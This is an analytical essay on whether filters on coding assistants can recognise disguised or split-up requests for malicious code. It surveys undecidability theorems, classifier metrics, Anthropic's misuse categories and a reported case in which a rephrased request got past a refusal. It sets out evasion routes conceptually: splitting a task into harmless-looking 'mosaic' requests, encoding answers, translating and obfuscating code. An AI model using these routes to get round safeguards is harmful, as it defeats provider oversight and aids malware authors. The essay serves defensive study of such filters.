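# Detecting functionally equivalent rewrites of harmful code requested from coding assistants

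## What a filter on a coding assistant sees, and when two programs count as the same

A coding assistant is a language model that writes, explains and repairs software on request. Many now work as agents that repeatedly open files, run commands and read the results before taking the next step. The companies that run these assistants forbid some uses, especially writing malicious software, and enforce the ban with automatic checks. A user who cannot get a forbidden program by asking directly may ask for it in disguise, in another language, or a piece at a time. Detecting functionally equivalent rewrites means recognising that it is still the same program.

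People disagree about how well filters can detect rewrites of harmful code. Some think no filter can recognise every rewrite. Others think a good classifier can judge what code is for, however it is written. A third group thinks providers should look less at the code and more at who is asking for it. All three views depend on what information a check receives and on when two programs count as the same.

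### The layers a request passes through

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, describes a layered defence: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run around it, and offline detection of abuse. Anthropic gives much the same list for its Claude Fable 5 model and adds access controls. Here, "filter" means any automatic check that decides whether to allow a request or an answer.

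Refusal is the assistant's own decision, learned in training, not to help. The assistant bases it on its working context, which includes the conversation so far and, for an agent, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. Earlier conversations are normally absent from that context, but account history can still affect refusals indirectly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary and applies it to accounts that it rates as higher risk.

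A classifier is a separate model that scores text or code for likely misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes any such monitor by three choices: which part of the exchange it reads, at which messages it produces a score, and how it computes that score. The choice of what to read matters most for rewrites. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can connect a message with earlier ones, which a classifier that reads one message at a time cannot do. If it also reads tool calls, it has the agent's actions as well as the user's words. Some classifiers read the assistant model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes such a probe, which screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second, larger classifier. Because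 these checks run during the exchange, they can stop an answer before the user has all of it.

Companies keep their classifiers private, so outside researchers often test guard models instead. These are published general-purpose classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe.

Log review covers the most activity and happens last. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who can look for patterns such as repeated attempts at the same restricted task. The company may then add monitoring, restrict the account or ban it, but the user may already have the program by then.

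This layer is also limited by the records available to it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, asks businesses that build on its models to attach an identifier to each end user. If a business doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the whole business's access over one customer's behaviour. OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it has less to review afterwards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals looser filters, normally requires them to accept data retention so that the company can watch for misuse.

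A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and judges them together, but even a long record can miss relevant requests. OpenAI warns in its threat model that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole, and no company's logs include the requests the same person made to a competitor.

### Functional equivalence

Two programs are functionally equivalent if an outside observer would see them behave the same on every input. Let P(x) be everything the observer could record when program P runs on input x: what it prints, which files it changes, what it sends over a network, and whether it ever stops. Then P and Q are equivalent when P(x) = Q(x) for every x.

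Insertion sort and merge sort return the same answer for every list of numbers but share hardly a line of code. Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and slides each number back until it sits in order among the numbers before it. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, then joins the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Given 5, 2, 9, 1, both return 1, 2, 5, 9. A filter that compared the text of the two programs would be unlikely to match them.

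Even for sorting routines, equivalence depends on what counts as behaviour and which inputs are considered. On a million numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million, so their running times differ noticeably. They are equivalent only if running time does not count as behaviour, which is the usual convention. A third routine, heapsort, gives the same output as both on plain numbers. But if the list holds people sorted by age, heapsort may reverse the order of two people of the same age, which the other two routines, as programmers normally write them, never do.

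Requiring the same behavior on "every input" is also a strict condition. Suppose a routine sorts correctly up to ten thousand entries and drops the last entry of anything longer. It is not equivalent to merge sort, but a million tests on short lists would not reveal the difference. One counterexample disproves equivalence, but no number of successful tests can prove it over an unlimited set of inputs. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

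### Why misuse needs a looser notion

The strict definition of functional equivalence is much too demanding for harmful programs. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Two ransomware programs might display different messages, work through the folders in a different order and use different ciphers. Their outputs would then differ on nearly every input, so they would not be functionally equivalent, even though they do the victim the same harm.

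For a filter, two programs count as the same if they have the same effect. For programs P and Q and input x, this can be written as e(P(x)) = e(Q(x)), where e keeps only the part of the behaviour that matters, in this case whether the owner has lost the use of the files. Strict equivalence is the special case in which e keeps everything. The inputs also need to be restricted, since what a program would do on a machine no attacker will ever touch is irrelevant.

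Someone has to choose e, and the mathematics does not determine which choice is right. If e keeps too much detail, rewording a ransom note produces a different program. If it keeps too little, such as only "encrypts files", the disk encryption on an ordinary laptop falls into the same class as ransomware. For the purposes of misuse, a rewrite is a program or request whose form has changed but whose relevant effect has not. Much of the disagreement about filters is about who can specify that effect and how precisely.

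### Changed form, changed language, division into pieces

The simplest rewrite changes a program's form but keeps its programming language, such as renaming every variable in merge sort or replacing its recursion with a loop. Programmers often make such changes for good reasons. Obfuscation is a rewrite meant to make code harder to read or analyse without changing what it does. Anthropic lists obfuscation, as a form of defence evasion, among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block, but acknowledges that defenders regularly practise defence evasion too.

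A change of language can mean rewriting the program in another programming language, such as turning a Python sorting routine into C, or making the request in a human language other than English. Changing the language of the request need not alter the program, so a classifier that reads the answer may find exactly the same code as before. Translation alone is weak evidence of intent. Anthropic lists translating code into more secure languages among the benign uses that its classifiers should leave alone.

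Decomposition splits one task into smaller requests, each of which may look harmless alone. In Pramod and colleagues' formal definition, a user with a harmful goal h sends sub-requests q₁ to qₖ that together suffice for h, though no single one does. In the set of harmful tasks they use, k ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. A harmless parallel is asking on Monday for a function that cuts a list in half and on Thursday for one that joins two sorted lists, neither of which is a sorting routine by itself.

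Decomposition therefore poses a different problem for a filter. When only the form or the language has changed, the whole program still appears in one exchange, and the filter has to recognise it. When the user has split the program across several requests, no single answer is equivalent to it in even the loosest sense. Even the best classifier will miss the program if it reads one message at a time, so a filter needs access to the earlier messages before it can recognise what they add up to.

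### Behaviour, purpose and permission

Even a perfect test of whether two programs behave the same would not be enough to identify harmful code, because harm depends on more than behaviour. A program that copies every document on a computer to a remote server is a backup service if the owner installed it and theft if a stranger did, and comparing code cannot distinguish these cases because the program is the same in both.

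Security work is full of such dual-use programs, which serve both defence and attack. Professional testers break into systems at the owner's invitation, using the same methods as criminals. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company applies the same logic to its releases. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use can apply for Mythos.

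A program's form can suggest whether a user has permission to examine it. Fable 5.1's filters let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that a compiler produces from source code. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source and attackers often do not. A program's source and binary are supposed to behave identically, so the filters deliberately treat two equivalent programs differently. This policy seems sensible, and it means that treating equivalent programs alike cannot be a filter's only goal.

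### Measuring recognition

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Unlike the other two measures, precision also depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is rare.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter with 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The filter flags 95 of the malicious accounts and 99,990 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Its precision is 95 out of 100,085, or about 0.09%, which means it flags more than a thousand innocent accounts for each malicious one. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to about 0.1%, while lowering the false-positive rate can increase it far more.

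| False-positive rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks, because their builders collect harmful cases on purpose. The main decomposition set of Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones. On this set, the filter with 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 90%. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid scores that shift with the proportion of harmful cases, and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but as the table shows, a provider that suspended accounts at that rate would soon lose most of its customers.

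Adding a second check can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose a fast first check flags 10% of innocent accounts, and a slower second check examines only the flagged accounts and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. The combined false-positive rate is 0.1%. The second check also lowers recall. If each check catches 95% of the malicious accounts that reach it, the two together catch about 90%. It matters as much whether errors are counted per message or per user. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages will flag about 9.5% of innocent users who send a hundred messages each, if its errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster on people whose ordinary work looks suspicious, such as security researchers.

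Providers choose how to balance this trade-off. Anthropic blocks a band of mostly harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", to miss fewer harmful ones. The margin can shrink as classifiers improve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If recall held steady and the tests resembled ordinary traffic, nearly all of the blocks eliminated were false positives. In the example above, the same reduction would lower the false-positive rate from 10% to 4.5% and raise precision from 0.09% to 0.2%.

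Researchers also often report AUC, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two harmful cases score 9 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.83. Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction arrives inside a document or message that the agent reads. The results depended heavily on what the monitor judged. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52.

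AUC has an important weakness when misuse is rare. It averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.1%, where a provider with a million accounts would want to operate, contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC. A detector could catch no misuse in that range and still have an AUC of 0.999.

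## The view that no filter can recognise every rewrite

The best argument for this view is mathematical. A filter that reads code is itself a program, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that there are limits to what one program can determine about another. If those limits apply to filters, more training data won't remove them. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, fully accepts this view. It attributes the gap between what agents can do and what rules can check to mathematics, calling it "not an engineering failure".

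### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the central theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1953. It is about what programs do, not how they are written. "Contains the word *print*" is a property of a program's text, which any text editor can check. "Prints 'hello'" is a property of behaviour, so two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

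The proof for "hello" relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and every input x, whether M eventually stops when run on x. Suppose someone had a perfect hello-checker, which could always determine whether a program ever prints "hello".

1. Take any program M and any input x.
2. Write a new program T that runs M on x, throws away anything M prints, and then prints "hello".
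3. If M stops, T reaches its last line and prints "hello". If M runs forever, T never gets that far and prints nothing.
4. The checker's answer about T therefore reveals whether M stops on x.

Writing T is mechanical and doesn't require knowing whether M stops. A perfect hello-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

T can be very short and still be hard to judge. For example, M could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. A correct answer about T would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

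If the "hello" in T's last line is replaced with some other behaviour, the same argument shows that no algorithm can always detect that behaviour. The argument also shows why functional equivalence is undecidable. T and a copy without the last line behave identically exactly when M never stops, so a perfect equivalence test would also solve the halting problem.

Rice's original theorem judges programs by the results they return, but a program can do damage without ever returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, address this by proving the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. They also point out that running a program can confirm that it prints "hello", but no procedure can confirm, for every program that never prints it, that it never will. So, in general, testing can show that a program is harmful but not that it is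 safe.

### Viruses and their rewritten copies

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied this kind of reasoning to computer security. He defined a virus as a program that spreads by inserting copies of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. If D were a perfect virus detector, someone could write a program that runs D on itself, then spreads if D clears it and does nothing if D flags it. D would be wrong about this program in either case, so no perfect detector can exist.

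Cohen applied the same argument to rewrites. Suppose D is now a test of equivalence, and two versions of one program each run D on the pair. If D classifies them as equivalent, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If D classifies them as different, neither prints anything and they behave alike. D is wrong in both cases, and since both versions in Cohen's example also spread as viruses, he concluded that equivalence is undecidable even between two descendants of the same virus.

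He also considered judging programs by what they do when they run, but found that his definition of a virus included ordinary tools. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus because it modifies another program to include an evolved copy of itself.

Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved that there is a single virus, counting all its rewritten versions as one, that no detector can recognise in every version without also flagging clean programs. This holds even if the detector is allowed to mistake other viruses for this one. Cohen's earlier theorem shows that every detector misjudges some virus, but leaves open whether another detector might catch that virus. Cohen thought that defenders could catch any virus they already knew about, and wrote that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected", which was too optimistic for viruses that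 rewrite themselves. Chess and White's result bears directly on rewrites because it means that defenders can have a particular program in mind and still lack a perfect test for its variants.

In a review of similar theorems, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list two more undecidable problems that matter here: matching malware samples against a set of templates, and detecting behaviour that starts only after a trigger.

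### From viruses to language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply Rice's theorem to filters on language models. They distinguish syntactic filters, which match fixed patterns, from semantic filters, which classify text by its meaning or programs by what they do. Because models read and write programs, a perfect semantic filter would have to decide a non-trivial property of program behaviour, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible for both requests and answers. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are bounded.

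They therefore give another argument that does hold for bounded outputs. It assumes that the filter reads only the answer, that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user specifies, and that forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded, provided the user can decode it. Any innocent-looking answer might then be encoded forbidden text. A filter without the key cannot rule this out, so to be consistent it has to permit everything or nothing.

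The logic is sound, but the standard is so extreme that even a sorted list of numbers is suspect, because somebody might be able to read it as a cipher. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the strict result does not cover "global filters", which check the user's request as well as the model's answer. A classifier that reads the whole conversation is a global filter, so it has access to the user's instruction to encode the answer. Judging every such instruction correctly is still undecidable in general, but the filter no longer has to treat all answers alike.

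Glukhov and colleagues also make an argument about decomposition, which does not depend on undecidability. They write a forbidden output as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted part and S is the structure that joins the parts. If a user obtains each part in a separate conversation, which they call a mosaic prompt, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never has w or S to examine. In the merge sort example, the parts are the cutting and joining functions, and S is the rule for applying them repeatedly.

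Requesting a forbidden text in permitted parts depends on what the user already knows, since the user has to supply S and work out which parts to request. For example, the letters of the alphabet are permitted parts of every forbidden text, but useless to anyone who doesn't already have the text. How much a user gains depends on how the difficulty is divided between the parts and their assembly, which Glukhov and colleagues think has to be assessed case by case.

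### Filters with less computing power than the model

A classifier that screens all of a provider's traffic has to be cheap to run, so it normally has far less computing power than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem about this gap. Their main result concerns filters that read prompts, and it rests on these assumptions:

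- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Its designers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights and architecture when in use.
- The filter lets ordinary harmless prompts through with high probability, and there are many different harmless prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many processors. Cryptographers have good candidates, whose security rests on unproved assumptions.

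The conclusion is that, for some language models, an attacker can easily make harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. On those prompts, the filter's recall nearly equals its false-positive rate, and its AUC is about 0.5. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would block harmless prompts at the same rate as harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to models that cooperate with the malicious user, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, no filter that runs in a feasible amount of time can pick out the harmful prompts, even one as powerful as the model. They also prove a theorem about filters on answers, which covers filters that run for longer than the model. However, that theorem assumes that neither the model nor the filter can look up whether an answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to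 build where harm is easy to judge, so the theorem matters for code only to the extent that harmful code is hard to recognise.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes a little further, saying that systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe". The theorem proves only that some models exist which such filters cannot protect, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior". They argue that contrived weaknesses can become real, citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves stole more than 60 million dollars through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model behaves like the constructed one. The theorem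 also doesn't cover filters that read a model's internal activations, such as Anthropic's probe, because it assumes that the filter works from outside the model.

### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, showed that no obfuscator can completely disguise every program. Their ideal, the "virtual black box", requires that the disguised program do the same thing as the original, and that anyone who holds the disguised code can efficiently learn only what they could have learned by running the program on inputs of their choice.

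The ideal fails because code, unlike a sealed box, can be given to another program as input. Let a and b be long random numbers. Program C returns b when its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on a for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only try inputs on C will almost certainly never find a, so C will look like a program that always returns 0. But anyone who has the code of both programs, however well disguised, can run D on C, get 1, and learn that C does not always return 0. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one that no obfuscator can hide.

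Barak and colleagues proved that some programs cannot be perfectly disguised, though they call their example "somewhat contrived". Their theorem helps filters less than it appears to, because it does not imply that anyone can unmask a given harmful program.

Barak and colleagues also disproved one general form of a scaled-down Rice's theorem for circuits, which take inputs of a fixed size and always finish. Rice's theorem itself does not apply to circuits, since one could in principle try every input. The scaled-down version was that reading a circuit's description never makes a question about its behaviour feasible to answer if trying inputs alone would not. The disproof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. So reading code can sometimes reveal much more than running it, which is mildly encouraging for a classifier that reads code.

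Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker ideal in the same paper, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm should be able to determine which one it was. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve this, given four assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

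Such an obfuscator hides a program's origins. If somebody wrote insertion sort and merge sort for lists of a fixed length, padded them to the same size and obfuscated one, nobody could feasibly tell from the result which it had been. A filter that looked for familiar fragments of either routine would find nothing useful. But anyone who ran the result could see that it sorts lists. Indistinguishability obfuscation also gives no direct guarantee about two programs that behave differently, so a filter that tests behaviour can still detect whatever it could before.

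One slow obfuscator of this kind replaces each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that does the same thing. It would also be a perfect equivalence test for programs of equal size, since it would replace equivalent programs with the same one. But finding that first program can take impossibly long. Constructions that cryptographers call efficient can be impractical too. One early implementation needed 31 gigabytes to represent a circuit of 16 logic gates. The obfuscators that programmers use every day are much faster, but no comparable proof supports them.

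### Do the theorems apply in practice?

The theorems of Rice, Cohen, and Chess and White rule out a filter that always answers and is always right, but a filter can make misuse harder without meeting that standard. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and Chess and White thought that their result would have little immediate effect on real-world virus detection. The theorems no longer apply if any one of several demands on the filter is relaxed.

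A filter can catch every harmful rewrite if it also blocks some harmless programs. For example, a filter meant to stop programs that print "hello" could block every program containing an output command, but it would also block nearly every program worth writing. Amer and colleagues prove that when a policy is undecidable and the model can produce any text, every filter that catches all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones, though these may be outputs that nobody ever requests. They also show that, for any given pattern of use, there is a filter that misses nothing and wrongly blocks as small a share of outputs as one likes. Their proof gives no general way to find that filter. Providers already over-block on purpose, and how much they need to do so is a practical question.

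A filter can also check only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Whether a program prints "hello" within its first million steps is decidable, because one can run it for that long and look. I think this weakens the inference from Rice's theorem considerably, because criminals want software that works in a reasonable time. A program that does its damage only after refuting Goldbach's conjecture is a counterexample to perfect detection, but it is of little use to criminals because it may never do any damage.

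Checking every possible input can still take too long. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Amer and colleagues point out that limiting the length of answers makes an exact filter possible in principle, because the set of forbidden answers becomes finite. But there are more than 10^1977 possible texts of a thousand keyboard characters, so nobody could build the filter as a list.

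Another option is to accept a filter that makes mistakes at a measured rate. Cohen himself suggested accepting both false positives and false negatives to catch a large number of viruses, and none of the undecidability theorems sets a minimum for the average error. But an average error rate over ordinary traffic can be misleading when some users are searching for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per request at no less than α × σ × λ, where α is the share of requests that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least damage such an answer does. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs a million dollars, the expected loss is at least five dollars per request, however accurately the filter handles the other requests.

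NIST, the US standards agency, has proved that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every prompt an adaptive attacker might try. It sensibly concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their defences.

Defenders can sometimes avoid having to predict what a program will do by monitoring it as it runs. A monitor that watches the program's output and can stop it at any moment can prevent it from printing "hello" by waiting until "hell" has appeared and blocking the "o". Amer and colleagues prove that such monitoring is exact if defenders can list the harmful actions, observe every action and stop each one in time. A provider may be able to meet these conditions for an agent working on machines the provider controls, but not for code that a user copies and runs elsewhere. In that case, the last action the provider can stop is handing over the code, and deciding whether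 to allow that again requires predicting what the code will do.

*The Two Boundaries* is therefore right that no algorithm can check every program against a rule about behaviour. The undecidability theorems are a good reason to distrust any promise of a perfect filter, but they don't show how often a filter will err. Glukhov and colleagues' encoding argument still holds when outputs are bounded, but only against filters that read only the answers.

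The result of Ball and colleagues is harder to dismiss. It already allows for bounded prompts and a measured error rate, and over-blocking doesn't help the filter unless it blocks harmless prompts as often as harmful ones. But real models may not resemble the one in the proof. The mosaic argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on undecidability or cryptography and holds even if the filter judges every answer correctly. But it assumes that the filter judges each conversation separately, which a stateful monitor does not do.

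## The view that classifiers can judge what code is for

The companies that run coding assistants don't promise perfect filters. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. These companies argue that a filter can be useful without proving anything about programs, as long as it recognises what a request is for, and what the answer would probably do, often enough to make misuse take a lot of effort.

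### Recognising purpose without comparing programs

An equivalence test compares two programs, so a provider can use it to catch a rewrite only if it already has a copy of the original. A newly invented harmful program has no original to compare against. A classifier instead assigns a single program to a category. Like a programmer, it can put insertion sort and merge sort under "sorts a list" without comparing them, and it can do the same for an unpublished sorting method. In the earlier notation, it estimates the relevant effect e(P(x)) directly instead of checking whether it matches that of a known program Q.

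The conversation often makes it easier to judge what code is for. A user has to describe a program well enough for the assistant to write it, and a description that hides the program's purpose may produce the wrong program. OpenAI makes use of this with classifiers that read the model's activations. If the activations show signs that the model is about to write something harmful, OpenAI pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A disguise may have to mislead the model to get past such a classifier, but the user needs that same model to understand the request. The argument is weaker when a user splits a task into pieces, because an assistant can write each piece well without knowing what it is for.

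### Anthropic's four categories

After returning Fable 5 to service in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains the model's classifiers to distinguish. It defines an exploit in this list as code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing, modifying or debugging malware; evading antivirus software | Block everything |
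| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

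Anthropic prohibits some uses because they help attackers far more than defenders. The categories depend on purpose and effect, so similar technical work can fall into different ones. Ordinary debugging and studying how malware works are benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. A classifier therefore has to identify both what the code is and what the user wants to do with it.

One of the boundaries depends on what other models can do, rather than on the code or the user's intentions. Finding a flaw is high-risk if no other widely available model could find it and low-risk if many could. The same request about the same code can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it means the classifier needs retraining as other models improve.

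Two of the prohibited uses, modifying malware and obfuscating code to evade defences, apply to rewrites. A user who supplies a harmful program and asks for a version that looks different has made a prohibited request, and a classifier can detect this from the request even if the new version is unlike anything it has encountered.

How much this helps depends on the request. The classifier can apply the ban on modifying malware only if it recognises the supplied program as malware, which is the original problem. A request for obfuscation is easier to spot, since the user has to ask for it, but software companies also obfuscate their products to make them harder to copy. And if the user supplies a program that someone else has disguised and asks for an unrelated change, the request may contain no sign of the disguise.

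### How the safety margin works

As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Lowering the score at which a classifier blocks requests stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In an invented example, a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests about security arrive in a month. If the provider blocks everything above 80, it stops 900 of the harmful requests (90% recall) and 2,000 of the harmless ones (a 2% false-positive rate). If it lowers the threshold to 60, it stops 980 harmful requests (98%) and 10,000 harmless ones (10%). The provider blocks about two harmless requests for each harmful one at the first threshold, but lowering the threshold blocks another 100 harmless requests for each additional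 harmful one.

Widening the margin can still be worthwhile against rewrites. If a disguise lowers a request's score from 90 to 75, the request gets under the first threshold but not the second. Anthropic similarly argues that many jailbreaks let a user into the margin, where requests are probably harmless anyway, without reaching the dangerous behaviour beyond it.

The margin works only against disguises that lower the score a little. If a rewrite looks just like ordinary programming, the provider would have to block ordinary programming to catch it.

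### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. The company told CyberScoop that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Three days later the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Because the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

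Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then made a more ordinary request about the same code and manually turned the results into scripts that test whether a patch works.

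Techzine reports that Moussouris concluded no jailbreak had occurred. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, and she argued in her own post that defence improves when defenders find the bugs that attackers find and fix them faster. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's reaction "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Fortune (2026) gives a milder version of her view, that there was an easy jailbreak but Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than a hundred security experts joined the call for the government to lift the controls.

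In its defence, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results would have been little help to an attacker, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards had worked. Fable 5 refused one request and granted another that led to much the same information, which is the mistake a filter makes when it fails to recognise a rewrite. Anthropic itself calls the behaviour a borderline case that the safeguards normally block out of caution. In the categories it published afterwards, developing exploits is high-risk, and Fable 5 should block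 it.

Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same code in different terms. A script that tests a patch often tries to trigger the flaw, so it also demonstrates the flaw to anyone who reads it. Whether the two requests count as the same depends on the choice of effect e. If e is revealing a vulnerability, the requests were close to equivalent and the filter treated them differently. If e is giving attackers an ability they lacked, neither request had that effect, and the mistake was refusing the first one.

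Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the second definition. Anthropic has been developing this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it runs from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating combines four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
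- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

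If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the Amazon finding would presumably also rate CJS-0. That rating would help a government decide whether to suspend a model, but it could also hide a classifier's failures to recognize harmful code. A classifier that was easy to fool could score well on this scale just because other models had become as capable as the one it protects.

### From one blocked technique to unseen ones

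In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also says that US government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block one technique.

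The 99% figure is recall on a technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tested or how much they varied. If they were close copies of the Amazon prompts, a classifier could score over 99% by learning their wording. To show that the classifier recognised the purpose, Anthropic would need to test it on rewordings by people who had not contributed to the training data.

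Anthropic says that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is one sign that it learned more than the wording. A filter that had memorised a few phrases would probably not do this, but neither should one that had learned to judge purpose, since the purpose of routine debugging is harmless. Most likely, the new classifier treats a broader range of coding requests as suspicious. It would then catch some unseen variants of the technique, but also flag harmless requests that resemble them.

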